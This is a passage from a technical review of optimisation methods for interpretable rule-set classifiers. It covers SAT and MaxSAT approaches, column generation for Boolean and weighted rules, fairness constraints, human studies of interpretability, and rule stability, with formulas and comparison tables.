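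It is less clear that the proofs lead to better classifiers. The branch-and-price results include only scores on the training samples. When Willemsen and colleagues compared methods on unseen samples, they included the greedy method as a deliberately trivial baseline. Its average score of 0.667 was below the 0.758 of column generation without branching, but close to the 0.694 of an earlier method that ran on 280 nodes of a supercomputer. The greedy method beat that earlier method in three of the five tests, though on a different split of the data. Willemsen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had compared methods for this problem with such a simple baseline before.

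### Exact methods without column generation

Other exact methods give the whole learning problem to a solver at once. One family uses *SAT solvers*, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) writes the rules one after another in a row of $N$ slots, each holding either a condition or the class label that ends a rule. Other variables track which cases still satisfy the current rule. The formula requires every case to satisfy at least one rule and no case to satisfy a rule for the wrong class. The solver tries $N = 1$, then 2, and so on. The first $N$ that works is the smallest possible, because the solver has shown that every smaller size fails. The size $N$ is the same measure as complexity.

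This method finds the smallest rule set that makes no mistakes on the training data. Such a set exists only if no two identical cases have different labels. The loan data don't meet this condition, since two of the four cells contain both repayers and defaulters. For such data, Yu and colleagues use *MaxSAT*, which lets the solver break some requirements for a penalty. Their MaxSAT version minimises the number of misclassified cases plus a penalty for each slot used, so it doesn't need Hamming loss.

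The formula's size grows with the number of slots times the number of cases times the number of columns. For the FICO data, with 9,871 cases and 347 columns, that product is nearly 70 million at 20 slots. Yu and colleagues tested their methods on 1,065 benchmarks made from 71 datasets, with a limit of half an hour each. The search for the smallest perfect set finished on 350 benchmarks when it handled each class separately, and on 196 when it handled all classes together. Handling them separately is valid because the smallest sets for the classes combine into a smallest set overall.

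Optimality is easiest to prove when the penalty is high enough to favor very simple models. The MaxSAT version finished on 1,024 benchmarks, nearly as many as RIPPER with 1,048, but only with a penalty so high that each slot had to reduce errors by half the size of the training set. With that penalty, the optimal model on more than 400 benchmarks was a single slot that predicts the same class for every example. With a tenth of the penalty, the MaxSAT version finished on 898 benchmarks.

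*A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) returns to listing the rules before choosing among them, but its list is exhaustive. It follows a classic method for simplifying logic circuits and discards redundant versions of the same rule. This was a few orders of magnitude faster than earlier logic-based methods. It works because the method only considers perfect sets, so it can ignore every rule that covers a case of the wrong class. Column generation cannot ignore these rules, since even "debt low" covers a defaulter.

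A mixed-integer program can instead treat the edges of the boxes as variables, free to lie anywhere, and use yes/no variables to record which cases lie inside. Liapis, Tsoka and Papageorgiou (2025), in *Interpretable Optimisation-Based Approach for Hyper-Box Classification*, use such a program for data with several classes and minimise both the number and the length of the rules. They report good accuracy and simple rule sets compared with well-known alternatives. Such programs need neither thresholds nor a pricing problem, but their relaxations tend to be weak. If debt spans a range of 10,000, a standard constraint linking a case to a box edge lets the relaxed program count a case 1,000 beyond the edge as 90% inside. The solver must then branch many times before its bound becomes useful.

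### What a proof leaves open

A proof that a Boolean rule set is optimal covers only boxes whose edges lie on the supplied thresholds. Finer thresholds can lower the optimum but never raise it, though they add columns and make the pricing problem harder to solve to completion.

On larger datasets there is usually no proof of optimality, and Lawless and colleagues describe column generation with a time limit as a faster heuristic. A proof about Hamming loss also wouldn't cover the final rule set, because they choose the one with the fewest errors from the sets the solver kept while searching for the lowest Hamming loss.

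Proving that a rule set minimises Hamming loss does not prove that it minimises errors. Lawless and colleagues tested how much this matters by optimising each objective over the same pool of rules, taken from random forests. On the *adult* dataset, minimising Hamming loss took about 2 seconds on average and minimising errors about 280, with training accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% respectively. The second accuracy is probably lower because many of the error-minimising runs hit the time limit. Minimising errors had its largest advantage on a heart-disease dataset with 299 patients, where it reached 89.4% against 88.2%.

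An optimal fit to the training data does not guarantee good predictions for new cases. Tschernutter and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of boxes, the gap between the policy that is optimal on a sample of $n$ patients and the best policy of that size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the gap takes about four times as many patients. This result applies to the exact optimum, which is some reason to seek one, but in a small sample the best-fitting boxes may partly follow noise. On the heart-disease data, when Lawless and colleagues chose the final set by errors instead of Hamming loss, training accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.9% and accuracy on unseen patients fell from 78.9% to 77.9%. Both changes are small compared with the variation between test splits, which was around ten percentage points.

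## Weighted rules and added constraints

A Boolean rule set joins its rules with OR, so each rule must be either included or left out, and choosing the rules requires a step that finds a whole-number solution. If the rules cast weighted votes instead, fractional weights are valid and that step is unnecessary.

### A master problem without whole numbers

In *Rule Generation for Classification*, Röber, Lumadjeng, Akyüz and Birbil build a classifier of this kind. Each rule votes for one class and has a weight $w_k$ of zero or more. To classify a case, one adds up the weights of the rules it satisfies, separately for each class, and picks the class with the largest total. The master problem is a linear program:

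$$
\begin{aligned}
\min\;\; & \theta \sum_k c_k w_k + \sum_i v_i \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \sum_k a_{ik} w_k + v_i \ge 1, \quad v_i \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every case } i, \\
& w_k \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every rule } k .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $c_k$ is the penalty on rule $k$, for example its number of conditions, and $\theta$ sets how much that penalty matters. With two classes, $a_{ik}$ is 1 if case $i$ satisfies rule $k$ and the rule predicts the correct class, −1 if it predicts the wrong one, and 0 if the case doesn't satisfy the rule. The sum in the constraint is therefore the total weight of the rules that classify the case correctly minus the total weight of those that classify it incorrectly. The loss $v_i$ is zero if this margin is at least 1, and otherwise equals 1 minus the margin. This is the *hinge loss*, also used in support vector machines.

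Suppose that, for the fourteen loan applicants, the rules "debt low" and "debt high AND income high" vote for repayment and "debt high AND income low" votes for default, each with a weight of 1. The only errors are the two defaulters who each satisfy one of the first two rules. Each has a margin of −1 and a hinge loss of 2, for a total of 4. Replacing the second rule with "income high" leaves the predictions unchanged, but the defaulter with low debt and high income now has two wrong votes and a loss of 3, which raises the total to 5. Hinge loss therefore penalises overlapping boxes in this example much as Hamming loss does.

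The third rule would be pointless in a Boolean rule set, which rejects every uncovered applicant. In the weighted model, an applicant with no votes has a margin of 0 and a loss of 1, so leaving the rule out would add 4 to the total loss. A weighted model needs rules for the negative class too, which is one reason it tends to have more rules than a Boolean rule set.

The pricing problem looks for a rule with a negative reduced cost,

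$$ r_k = \theta c_k - \sum_i a_{ik}\beta_i , \qquad 0 \le \beta_i \le 1 , $$

where $\beta_i$ is the dual value of case $i$'s constraint. In the Boolean problem, every negative case inside a new box adds a fixed penalty of 1, because no other rule can undo the mistake. In a vote, other rules can. A defaulter whose margin is above 1 has a dual value of 0, so a new box that votes for repayment can cover that defaulter at no cost. Any case with a positive loss has a dual value of exactly 1, whether its margin is slightly too small or its prediction badly wrong.

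When an exact pricing search finds no improving rule, the fractional solution is the final classifier, and no other weighting of any rules has a lower total of hinge loss and rule cost. This rules out the missing-rule problem from the loan example. Röber and colleagues give up this guarantee by using decision trees for pricing and stopping after a limited number of rounds. They also discard rules with weights below 0.05 before predicting, so the model they test differs slightly from the linear program's solution.

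### More than two classes

With $q$ classes, the only change is that a wrong vote counts as $-1/(q-1)$ instead of $-1$. The problem still has one constraint per case, and there is no need to train a separate classifier for each class. In a three-class example from the paper, a case satisfies two rules for class 1, with weights 0.6 and 0.5, and one for class 3, with weight 0.3. If class 1 is correct, the margin is $1.1 - 0.15 = 0.95$ and the loss is 0.05. If class 3 is correct, the loss is 1.25.

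A loss of zero guarantees a correct prediction with two classes but not with three, though the paper treats it as a guarantee. Suppose there are three classes, and the rules for the correct class have a total weight of 2.5 while those for one other class have a total of 3. The margin is $2.5 - 1.5 = 1$, so the loss is zero, but the other class wins the vote.

The closest predecessor of this program is LPBoost, which Demiriz, Bennett and Shawe-Taylor published in 2002. It also uses column generation to find the weights of a linear program, but its columns are *weak learners*, simple classifiers of any type. LPBoost handles two classes, and each weak learner votes on every case. A rule votes only on cases inside its box, so most of the coefficients in this program are zero, which makes it easier to solve. Later researchers extended LPBoost to several classes by adding a constraint for every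 pair of a case and a class. This would require more than 600,000 constraints for *sensorless*, a dataset with 58,509 cases and 11 classes.

### Predicting probabilities and numbers

A vote gives a class but no probability. Wei, Dash and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Linear Rule Models*, use rules as the inputs of a regression. For yes/no outcomes this is logistic regression,

$$ \Pr(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k a_k , $$

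where $a_k$ is 1 if the case satisfies rule $k$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficients $\beta_k$ can be positive or negative, and a penalty proportional to their absolute size keeps most of them at zero. Longer rules have a higher penalty.

This objective is curved, so it isn't a linear program, but it is *convex*, meaning that any point with no downhill direction is a global minimum. Column generation therefore still works, with the slope of the objective in place of the reduced cost. For a rule that is not yet in the model, the slope is

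$$ \pm\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)\, a_{ik} + \theta_k , $$

where $\hat y_i$ is the current prediction for case $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome and $\theta_k$ is the rule's penalty. The plus sign applies to a positive coefficient and the minus sign to a negative one, so each round solves two pricing problems. The prediction errors take over the role of the dual values.

If the loan model starts with only a constant, it predicts a repayment probability of 8/14, or 0.57, for everyone. The error is −0.43 for each applicant who repaid and +0.57 for each who defaulted. "Debt low" has a total error of −1.57. "Debt high AND income low", which covers four applicants, all of whom defaulted, has a total error of +2.29. It therefore gives the steepest descent and would enter the model with a negative coefficient.

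Wei and colleagues begin with all the one-condition rules and refit the whole model whenever they add more, so rules that entered early can lose their weight, which doesn't happen in ordinary boosting. At the end they refit the surviving rules without the penalty, because it shrinks every coefficient towards zero. If the penalty used squared coefficients, splitting a coefficient between two copies of one rule would halve that rule's penalty without changing a prediction, and the algorithm might keep adding copies forever.

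They report better trade-offs between accuracy and complexity than earlier rule ensembles, including RuleFit, which extracts its candidate rules from hundreds of trees before fitting any weights. Their most accurate models were competitive with tree ensembles. Eckstein and colleagues use the same idea to predict numbers in their rule-enhanced regression, which finds its boxes by rectangular maximum agreement. They call its predictions promising but the method computation-intensive.

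### Accuracy and rule counts on 23 datasets

Röber and colleagues tested their weighted rules on 18 datasets with two classes and five with more. They compared them with the Boolean rule sets of Lawless and colleagues and with several methods for optimised decision trees, allowing each up to 300 seconds. The averages for the two-class datasets, on unseen cases, include these:

| Method | Accuracy | F1-score | Rules or leaves | Seconds |
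|---|---|---|---|---|
| weighted rules | 88.2% | 77.0% | 42 | 4 |
| Boolean rule set | 85.6% | 68.7% | 3 | 283 |
| sparse decision tree | 86.6% | 74.1% | 19 | 163 |
| tree by column generation | 87.7% | 78.5% | 579 | 165 |

The weighted model scores 2.6 percentage points higher than the Boolean one but uses about fifteen times as many rules. The Boolean learner seems to have done unusually badly in this test, however. On *tic-tac-toe*, where a short, perfect rule set exists, it reached 88.5%, while Lawless and colleagues report 100%. On *adult*, it returned four rules with a complexity of 24. The rule sets Lawless and colleagues report for *adult* had an average complexity of 88 and were three percentage points more accurate.

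Fourteen datasets appear in both papers, but the data or labels seem to differ on three. On the other eleven, the Boolean rule sets have an average accuracy of 85.1% in the newer test and 88.1% in the figures of Lawless and colleagues, while the weighted rules average 87.9%. The two papers divided the data differently, so these averages don't show that an OR is as accurate as a vote, but much of the weighted rules' apparent advantage may come from how the Boolean learner was run. The difference in speed is much larger and harder to explain this way.

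With more than two classes, the results vary widely:

| Dataset | Classes | Weighted rules | Number of rules | Single tree | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine | 3 | 97.2% | 14 | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| seeds | 3 | 90.5% | 10 | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| glass | 6 | 62.8% | 17 | 62.8% | 81.4% |
| ecoli | 8 | 77.9% | 7 | 79.4% | 88.2% |
| sensorless | 11 | 78.4% | 83 | 98.3% | 99.97% |

On *wine*, the 14 weighted rules match the accuracy of a boosted ensemble with 1,573 rules. On *sensorless*, the weighted rules are twenty points less accurate than a single decision tree, although that tree has 425 leaves. Over all 23 datasets, the weighted rule sets average 86.7% accuracy and 39 rules.

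### Taking rules from an existing forest

The same linear program can select from rules that another method has produced. An earlier version of *Rule Generation for Classification* trains a tree ensemble, turns every leaf into a rule, and solves the master problem once over all the rules. This needs no pricing, but the resulting weights are optimal only for the rules in those trees.

Across the 23 datasets, this selection lowered average accuracy from 87.7% to 86.8% for random forests, from 80.6% to 78.8% for AdaBoost (a boosting method), and from 88.8% to 83.7% for gradient boosting. With added fairness constraints, it removed between 82% and 94% of the rules on *compas*, a dataset of criminal defendants. The selection produces a new, smaller classifier that may disagree with the original ensemble on any particular case, because the program fits the true labels rather than the ensemble's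 predictions. The paper presents the selection as a way to interpret the ensemble, but it differs from a surrogate, which would be fitted to reproduce the ensemble's outputs.

### Can people still read a weighted vote?

Dash and colleagues argue that weighted rule ensembles are "not comparable to rule sets" in interpretability. A loan officer using a rule set can stop at the first satisfied rule because the rules are joined by OR, whereas a weighted vote requires the officer to find every satisfied rule, including those for the other class, and add up the weights.

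Röber and colleagues see the weights as an advantage because they show how important each rule is, whereas an OR treats a rule that covers five hundred cases the same as one that covers five. This argument has some merit when the rules rarely overlap, but overlap makes the weights harder to interpret. If two rules of equal length cover the same training cases and predict the same class, any division of weight between them gives the same loss and the same length penalty. The solver may give all the weight to one rule, making the other look worthless even though it would have worked equally well.

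### Limiting the gap in missed positives

Treating learning as an optimisation problem also lets one add requirements as constraints. Lawless and colleagues use such constraints to limit how much a Boolean rule set's error rates can differ between groups, such as men and women.

*Equality of opportunity* requires that the classifier miss the same share of positive cases in each group. In lending, applicants who would repay should be equally likely to get a loan whichever group they belong to. Exact equality usually costs too much accuracy, so the constraint allows a gap of up to $\epsilon$. With $P^A$ and $P^B$ for the positive cases in the two groups, it is

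$$ -\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{1}{|P^A|}\sum_{i \in P^A}\xi_i - \frac{1}{|P^B|}\sum_{i \in P^B}\xi_i \;\le\; \epsilon . $$

This creates a loophole. Until now nothing had to stop the solver from setting $\xi_i = 1$ for a covered positive case, because doing so only increased the loss. Suppose each group has 100 positive cases, the rules miss 30 in group A and 10 in group B, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The solver could declare 15 covered cases in group B to be missed and satisfy the constraint without treating anyone differently. Lawless and colleagues therefore add

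$$ C\xi_i + 2\sum_{k \in R_i} w_k \le C \qquad \text{for every } i \in P . $$

If the set contains any rule that covers case $i$, then $\xi_i$ must be below 1, so it must be 0 because it is a whole number. The factor of 2 is safe because every rule uses at least two units of the budget. But the constraint is weak in the linear relaxation. With a budget of 40, one fully selected rule lowers the cap on $\xi_i$ only to 0.95, so the constraint barely limits the loophole while the loop is generating rules.

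The selection variables do not appear in the gap constraint, so its dual value does not appear in the reduced cost, which becomes

$$ r_k = |N_k| - \sum_{i \in P_k} (\mu_i - 2\alpha_i) + \lambda c_k , $$

where $\alpha_i$ is the dual value of the added constraint. A positive case with a large $\alpha_i$ can even count against a rule that covers it.

The gap constraint still affects pricing through the weights $\mu_i$. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which the loss would fall as the allowed gap increased, and suppose group A has the higher rate of missed positives. If we ignore $\alpha_i$, the dual program caps $\mu_i$ at $1 + \gamma/|P^A|$ in group A and at $1 - \gamma/|P^B|$ in group B, instead of at 1 in both. With 100 positive cases in each group and $\gamma = 20$, a missed case has weight 1.2 in group A and 0.8 in group B. The search therefore favours boxes that cover positive cases in group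 A, where the current rules miss a larger share.

### Equalized odds and its Hamming version

*Equalized odds* also requires similar false-positive rates. As in the objective, Lawless and colleagues count the selected rules that cover each negative case instead of counting errors:

$$ -\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{1}{|N^A|}\sum_{i \in N^A}\sum_{k \in R_i} w_k - \frac{1}{|N^B|}\sum_{i \in N^B}\sum_{k \in R_i} w_k \;\le\; \epsilon . $$

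This constraint contains the selection variables, so it changes the pricing objective. If group A has the higher count and $\gamma'$ is the dual value, covering a negative case adds $1 + \gamma'/|N^A|$ to the reduced cost in group A and $1 - \gamma'/|N^B|$ in group B. For a large enough $\gamma'$, the second amount is negative. Wrongly accepting people in group B then lowers the reduced cost, because it also narrows the gap between the groups.

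Lawless and colleagues prove that a rule set can satisfy the Hamming version exactly and still have an arbitrarily large gap in actual false-positive rates. For example, each group could have 100 negative cases, with 100 rules available. Each rule covers a different case in group A, but all of them cover the same single case in group B. If the solver selects every rule, the average number of rules covering a negative case is 1 in both groups, so the constraint holds even with $\epsilon = 0$. The false-positive rate, however, is 100% in group A and 1% in group B.

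Their proof shows that the constraint permits such a set, but not that the solver would choose it, because the proof uses only negative cases, for which the best rule set would be empty. But if each rule also covers four positive cases of its own, two from each group, selecting all the rules minimises the loss. A complexity budget $C$ again limits the disparity, keeping one group's false-positive rate to at most $C/2$ times the other's, plus $\epsilon$.

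On the training data in their experiments, the Hamming version kept the actual gaps within the limit. On *compas* it was stricter than necessary.

### Boolean rule sets on adult, compas and default

The experiments use three standard datasets. *Adult* asks whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and *default* whether a client will default on a payment. The groups in both are men and women. *Compas* asks whether a defendant will reoffend, and the groups are racial. Without any fairness constraint, the Boolean rule sets had these results on unseen cases:

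| Dataset | Accuracy | Gap in missed positives |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 82.5% | 7.6 points |
| compas | 67.6% | 23.8 points |
| default | 82.0% | 1.3 points |

Lawless and colleagues then varied the permitted gap and compared their method with three other fair classification methods, two based on logistic regression and one on decision trees. The rule sets gave the best accuracy at each level of fairness on two of the three datasets, and on all three when the gap had to stay below 2.5 points. The fairer sets were only slightly longer. On *compas*, reducing the permitted gap from 50 points to one raised average complexity from 9.2 to 11.2.

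In one *compas* example, an unconstrained rule set classified 67.2% of unseen cases correctly, but its rate of missed positives differed between groups by 20 points and its rate of false positives by 22. An equalized-odds constraint of five points reduced these gaps to 1 and 3.4 points and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Equality of opportunity alone would be an odd choice for these data because a positive case is someone who reoffends, so the constraint equalises the mistakes that favour defendants but does not limit the gap in false positives, which harm them.

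Even the fairer rule set never predicts that a Black woman will reoffend. Black women who reoffended make up only 3% of the data, so these errors hardly affect the rate for either racial group. Lawless and colleagues suggest treating Black men, Black women, white men and white women as four groups and limiting the gap between each pair. Other definitions of fairness would need other constraints, and Vidal and Ferry note that some definitions are incompatible.

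### Weighted rules with fairness constraints

For weighted rules, Röber and colleagues limit how much the average loss $v_i$ can differ between groups, either within each class or over all classes together. This works for any number of classes and groups. The rule weights do not appear in these constraints, so the pricing problem keeps its form and only the dual values change.

Hinge loss only approximates errors, so limiting the gap in average loss does not limit the gap in error rates. The program also has the loophole that Lawless and colleagues closed. It requires $v_i$ to be at least the hinge loss but lets it be larger, so the solver can inflate the losses of the better-treated group without changing the predictions. This may partly explain why the constraint sometimes fails. On a dataset of school students, the constraint within each class lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 60.8% and the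 fairness score from 89.2 to 81.5.

The latest version of the paper compares the constrained weighted rules with the Boolean method of Lawless and colleagues. According to the earlier version, the fairness score is 100 minus the gaps in error rate, in percentage points, added up over the classes. Each cell gives accuracy first and fairness second:

| Dataset and constraint | Weighted rules | Boolean rule set |
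|---|---|---|
| adult, both error rates | 85.1% / 89.1 | 76.9% / 93.2 |
| compas, both error rates | 68.5% / 51.9 | 62.4% / 17.7 |
| default, both error rates | 82.6% / 97.9 | 82.1% / 87.7 |
| adult, missed positives | 85.8% / 92.4 | 81.5% / 64.9 |
| compas, missed positives | 65.6% / 98.8 | 66.1% / 63.9 |
| default, missed positives | 82.5% / 98.7 | 82.4% / 89.4 |

The weighted rules are fairer in five of the six comparisons. The exception is *adult* with both error rates constrained, where the Boolean set has an F1-score of 11%. Its fairness gap is small there because it rejects almost everyone, and rejecting everyone would make the gap zero.

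The *compas* figures are hard to reconcile with those of Lawless and colleagues. A score of 17.7 means gaps that total 82 points, about twice the total in their unconstrained example. They also found that the limit set in training held almost exactly on unseen cases. All the Boolean runs in the newer comparison used their full 300 seconds, which may explain some of the difference. The weighted rules' result on *compas* also differs between versions. In the earlier version, accuracy is 72.4% and the fairness score is 92.6, with both error rates constrained and a permitted gap of zero. In the latest version, where the permitted gap is chosen by cross-validation and the test uses a single held-out sample, the figures are 68.5% and 51.9.

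## What makes a set of boxes interpretable

The number of rules and conditions is a convenient measure of complexity for the solver, but using it assumes that people find rule sets with fewer rules and conditions easier to understand.

*On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) separates three meanings of "interpretable". A model is *comprehensible* if users make few mistakes when they apply it to new cases by hand, *justifiable* if it doesn't conflict with what they already know, and *plausible* if they are likely to accept it as an explanation. Complexity is at best a measure of comprehensibility. A model that always predicts the majority class is simple and perfectly comprehensible, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

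### Measures that disagree

Besides the number of rules and their length, one can measure *overlap* (how many cases lie in more than one box), *coverage* (how many cases a box, or the whole set, contains) and *stability* (how many of the same rules the learner finds again when the training data change slightly). Three rule sets for the loan data show how these can conflict:

| Rule set | Conditions | Applicants in both boxes | Applicants in each box |
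|---|---|---|---|
| debt low OR income high | 2 | 3 | 6 and 7 |
| debt low OR (debt high AND income high) | 3 | 0 | 6 and 4 |
| income high OR (debt low AND income low) | 3 | 0 | 7 and 3 |

All three sets give every applicant the same prediction. The overlapping set is the shortest and has the largest boxes. The other two have separate boxes and so have a lower Hamming loss here. They tie with each other, since both have a complexity of 5 and a Hamming loss of 2, the lowest possible with a complexity of 5 or less. Yet a reader would conclude that the lender looks mainly at debt from one set and mainly at income from the other.

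A small set can also be less stable than a larger one. With a budget of 2, the lender can have only one rule with one condition. The best is "debt low", with a Hamming loss of 4, compared with 5 for "income high". Removing two of the fourteen applicants, one who repaid with low debt and low income and the defaulter with high debt and high income, lowers the loss of "income high" to 3 and leaves that of "debt low" at 4. The best rule is then "income high", which changes the prediction for seven of the original applicants. With a budget of 4, the best set is "debt low OR income high" both before and after the removal.

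One box can cover most of a class, which a model's total number of boxes and conditions doesn't show. In *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025) build boxes for both classes of a breast-cancer dataset with 683 cases. Their models average 9.8 boxes and 28.4 conditions, but one box with four conditions contains 93.2% of the benign cases. The largest malignant box contains only 31.3% of the malignant cases. An earlier version of the method needed 37.7 boxes and 339.3 conditions, and Snyder and colleagues treat the reduction as a gain in interpretability. However, when a new case lies in no box, the method takes a vote among similar training cases, and a reader can't check that step from the boxes' conditions.

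### Tests with readers

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether a model's form affects how well people understand it. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about where a model separates the classes, and described the classes in writing. They did both faster and more accurately with decision sets than with rule lists, which fits the idea that readers of a list have to keep track of all the earlier rules. On average, the decision sets were also about a third the size of rule-based models from other methods, so size may explain part of the advantage.

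Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, kept the form fixed and varied the kind of complexity. They wrote decision sets by hand about imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Half of the experiments were about food and half about medicine. In their technical report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), one line of an example assigns dairy or vegetables to an alien that is calm, or grumpy in rainy weather.

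Each participant worked on three tasks. In *simulation*, they had to work out the model's recommendation for an alien. In *verification*, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the model. In the *counterfactual* task, they had to say whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't appear to get distracted. They estimated how many seconds each addition cost, counting only correct answers:

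| Addition to the decision set | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| one more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| one more term in the outcome | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| one more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| one more repetition of a relevant term | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A "new concept" here is a combination of conditions that works as a unit, such as a named group of symptoms. New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both domains, while repetition had no significant effect in either. The two measures of size had a significant effect in only one domain, and the paper's text and table disagree about which. To the researchers' surprise, people were 13 seconds faster for medicine and 8 seconds faster for food when the lines spelled out the combination each time instead of using a name defined elsewhere. This is some reason to spell out the conditions of a box, even if a label such as "risky borrower" would shorten the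 rules.

None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably showed up as extra time. Participants were less accurate and slower on the counterfactual task than on simulation, taking 14 to 21 seconds longer in the experiments on size. This difficulty matters for lending, where a rejected applicant is likely to ask whether a lower debt would have changed the decision.

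The results only partly support the usual complexity measure. Each extra line seemed to slow readers, but only by about a second. The researchers varied the length of the outcome, not the number of conditions needed to reach it, because people could skim the conditions for relevant terms. But in a Boolean rule set, every rule has the same outcome, "yes". The experiments therefore don't show how much an extra condition slows a reader, although conditions usually make up most of the complexity score.

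The findings of Lage and colleagues are also weaker evidence about overlap than they appear. Lage and colleagues treat separating the rules as equivalent to reducing repetition, and suggest that researchers should worry more about length and new concepts. But the rules "debt low" and "income high" share no feature and still overlap. Two boxes are completely separate only if they set incompatible limits on the same feature, so separating rules can require more repetition.

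All three tasks test whether someone can follow the model's logic, not whether a loan officer would spot a bad rule or know when to overrule the model. Lage and colleagues leave those questions to later work. More than half of the recruits failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who already handled logical rules fairly well.

### Short rules that people don't believe

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of learned rules that covered similar numbers of cases but often differed in length, and asked which rule was more plausible. The workers made 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs. Length made no clear difference for rules about traffic accidents and film ratings. For rules about the quality of life in cities and about poisonous mushrooms, people preferred the longer ones, with rank correlations between length and plausibility of 0.20 and 0.37 respectively.

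People may prefer longer rules partly because they misread "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" invites both groups, not just the people who belong to both, and a reader who takes a rule that way will think an extra condition makes the box bigger. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with people who had passed questions on the logical meaning of "and". The preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

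The mushroom rules suggest another reason. One short rule calls a mushroom poisonous if its odour is foul, which is true of 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. A rule from a different learner requires a white veil, close gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and covers 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The short rule is enough to tell the classes apart, while the long one describes what the mushroom looks like. Similarly, a trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but a description would also mention its size, ears and tusks. An optimiser that penalises each condition will always leave out such details if they don't exclude any more examples.

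Fürnkranz and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which also conflict. In a study of 100 students, participants found larger models easier to understand when they knew something about the topic and smaller ones easier when the topic was unfamiliar. In another study, doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short.

Which features a rule uses can matter as much as how many. In a study of city rankings, users gave low ratings to a rule that predicts a high quality of life in cities where at least one record was made and at least 22 companies or organisations are based. They gave a high rating to a rule that predicts it in cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics. The number 22 has no meaning outside the data, and neither do most decile thresholds. A lender can avoid some of these problems by removing features that nobody could defend and rounding thresholds to familiar amounts before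 the optimisation starts, though the fit will be somewhat worse.

People can also see an odd rule and object to it. Lage and colleagues recall a model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively, so fewer of them died. Researchers found the error by inspecting the model.

People are worse at judging how much evidence supports a rule. In a further experiment on films, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how many films each rule covered and what share it classified correctly. The share affected their preferences (correlation 0.24), but the number of films had no significant effect. Such readers might trust "debt low AND income low" more than "debt low" because everyone in the first rule's box repaid, even though that box holds only three applicants.

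### Different rules with the same score

An expert can inspect only the rules that the learner returns. In the loan data, the solver may return either of the two separate-box sets, and an expert who objects to one may never learn that the other exists. Snyder and colleagues face a similar choice when they remove redundant conditions from a box one at a time. The order of removal determines which conditions remain, and they note that an expert might choose a better order than their automatic one. Researchers call the collection of models that fit almost equally well a *Rashomon set*. Its members can differ in fairness, for example, or in the features they use.

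Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, make stability part of the optimisation. They compare two rule sets $A$ and $B$ by the share of rules they have in common,

$$\frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

and average this over all pairs of sets that a learner produces from different versions of the data. A value of 1 means that the rules never change. The first two sets in the loan table score 0.5 because they share "debt low". The two separate-box sets score 0, even though their predictions are identical. The measure therefore tracks whether the explanation stays the same, not whether the decisions do.

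MOSS starts with about a thousand candidate rules from a random forest. For each rule $k$ it records $\pi_k$, the proportion of resampled datasets in which the rule turns up. It then picks at most $K$ rules that fit the data as well as possible, subject to

$$\sum_k \pi_k z_k \ge \epsilon ,$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a selected rule. Raising $\epsilon$ forces it to use rules that recur more often, so a user can see how much accuracy each gain in stability costs.

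Liu and Mazumder tested this on 30 datasets where the task was to predict a number, using 15 rules per model. One competitor was the column generation method of Wei and colleagues for weighted rules. The ranks below are averages over the datasets, where 1 is the best of seven methods:

| Method | Accuracy rank | Stability rank | Average share of rules in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS (keeps the most frequent rules) | 5.7 | 1.3 | 0.64 |
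| MOSS, set for high stability | 3.9 | 2.3 | 0.56 |
| RuleFit | 6.0 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| column generation | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.33 |
| FIRE (selects rules for accuracy) | 3.1 | 5.9 | 0.29 |

Column generation was among the most accurate methods, but on average two of its models had only a third of their rules in common, even though any two training sets shared eight ninths of their cases. The measure is harsh, since it presumably treats "debt at most 1,000" and "debt at most 1,010" as unrelated, but Liu and Mazumder report consistent results with other measures of stability. These models used weighted rules for regression, so the figure for Boolean rule sets may well differ.

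Greater stability often meant only a small loss in explained variation. Compared with FIRE, MOSS lost about 2% of the explained variation and nearly tripled the stability score. In a case study on the diet of seabirds, FIRE explained 59% of the variation, but none of its rules appeared in every repeat of the analysis. MOSS explained 57%, and five of its rules appeared every time. SIRUS explained only 30%.

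Sets of five rules were markedly less stable, and also less accurate, than sets of more than ten. A tight limit on complexity may therefore produce a model that is easy to read but would be different if it were trained on another sample.

The stability constraint is linear, so one could add it when choosing the final Boolean rule set from the rules that column generation produced. Estimating each $\pi_k$ would first require running the loop on many resampled datasets, which would take a long time when a single run already uses its full time limit.

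### Boxes that cover more cases

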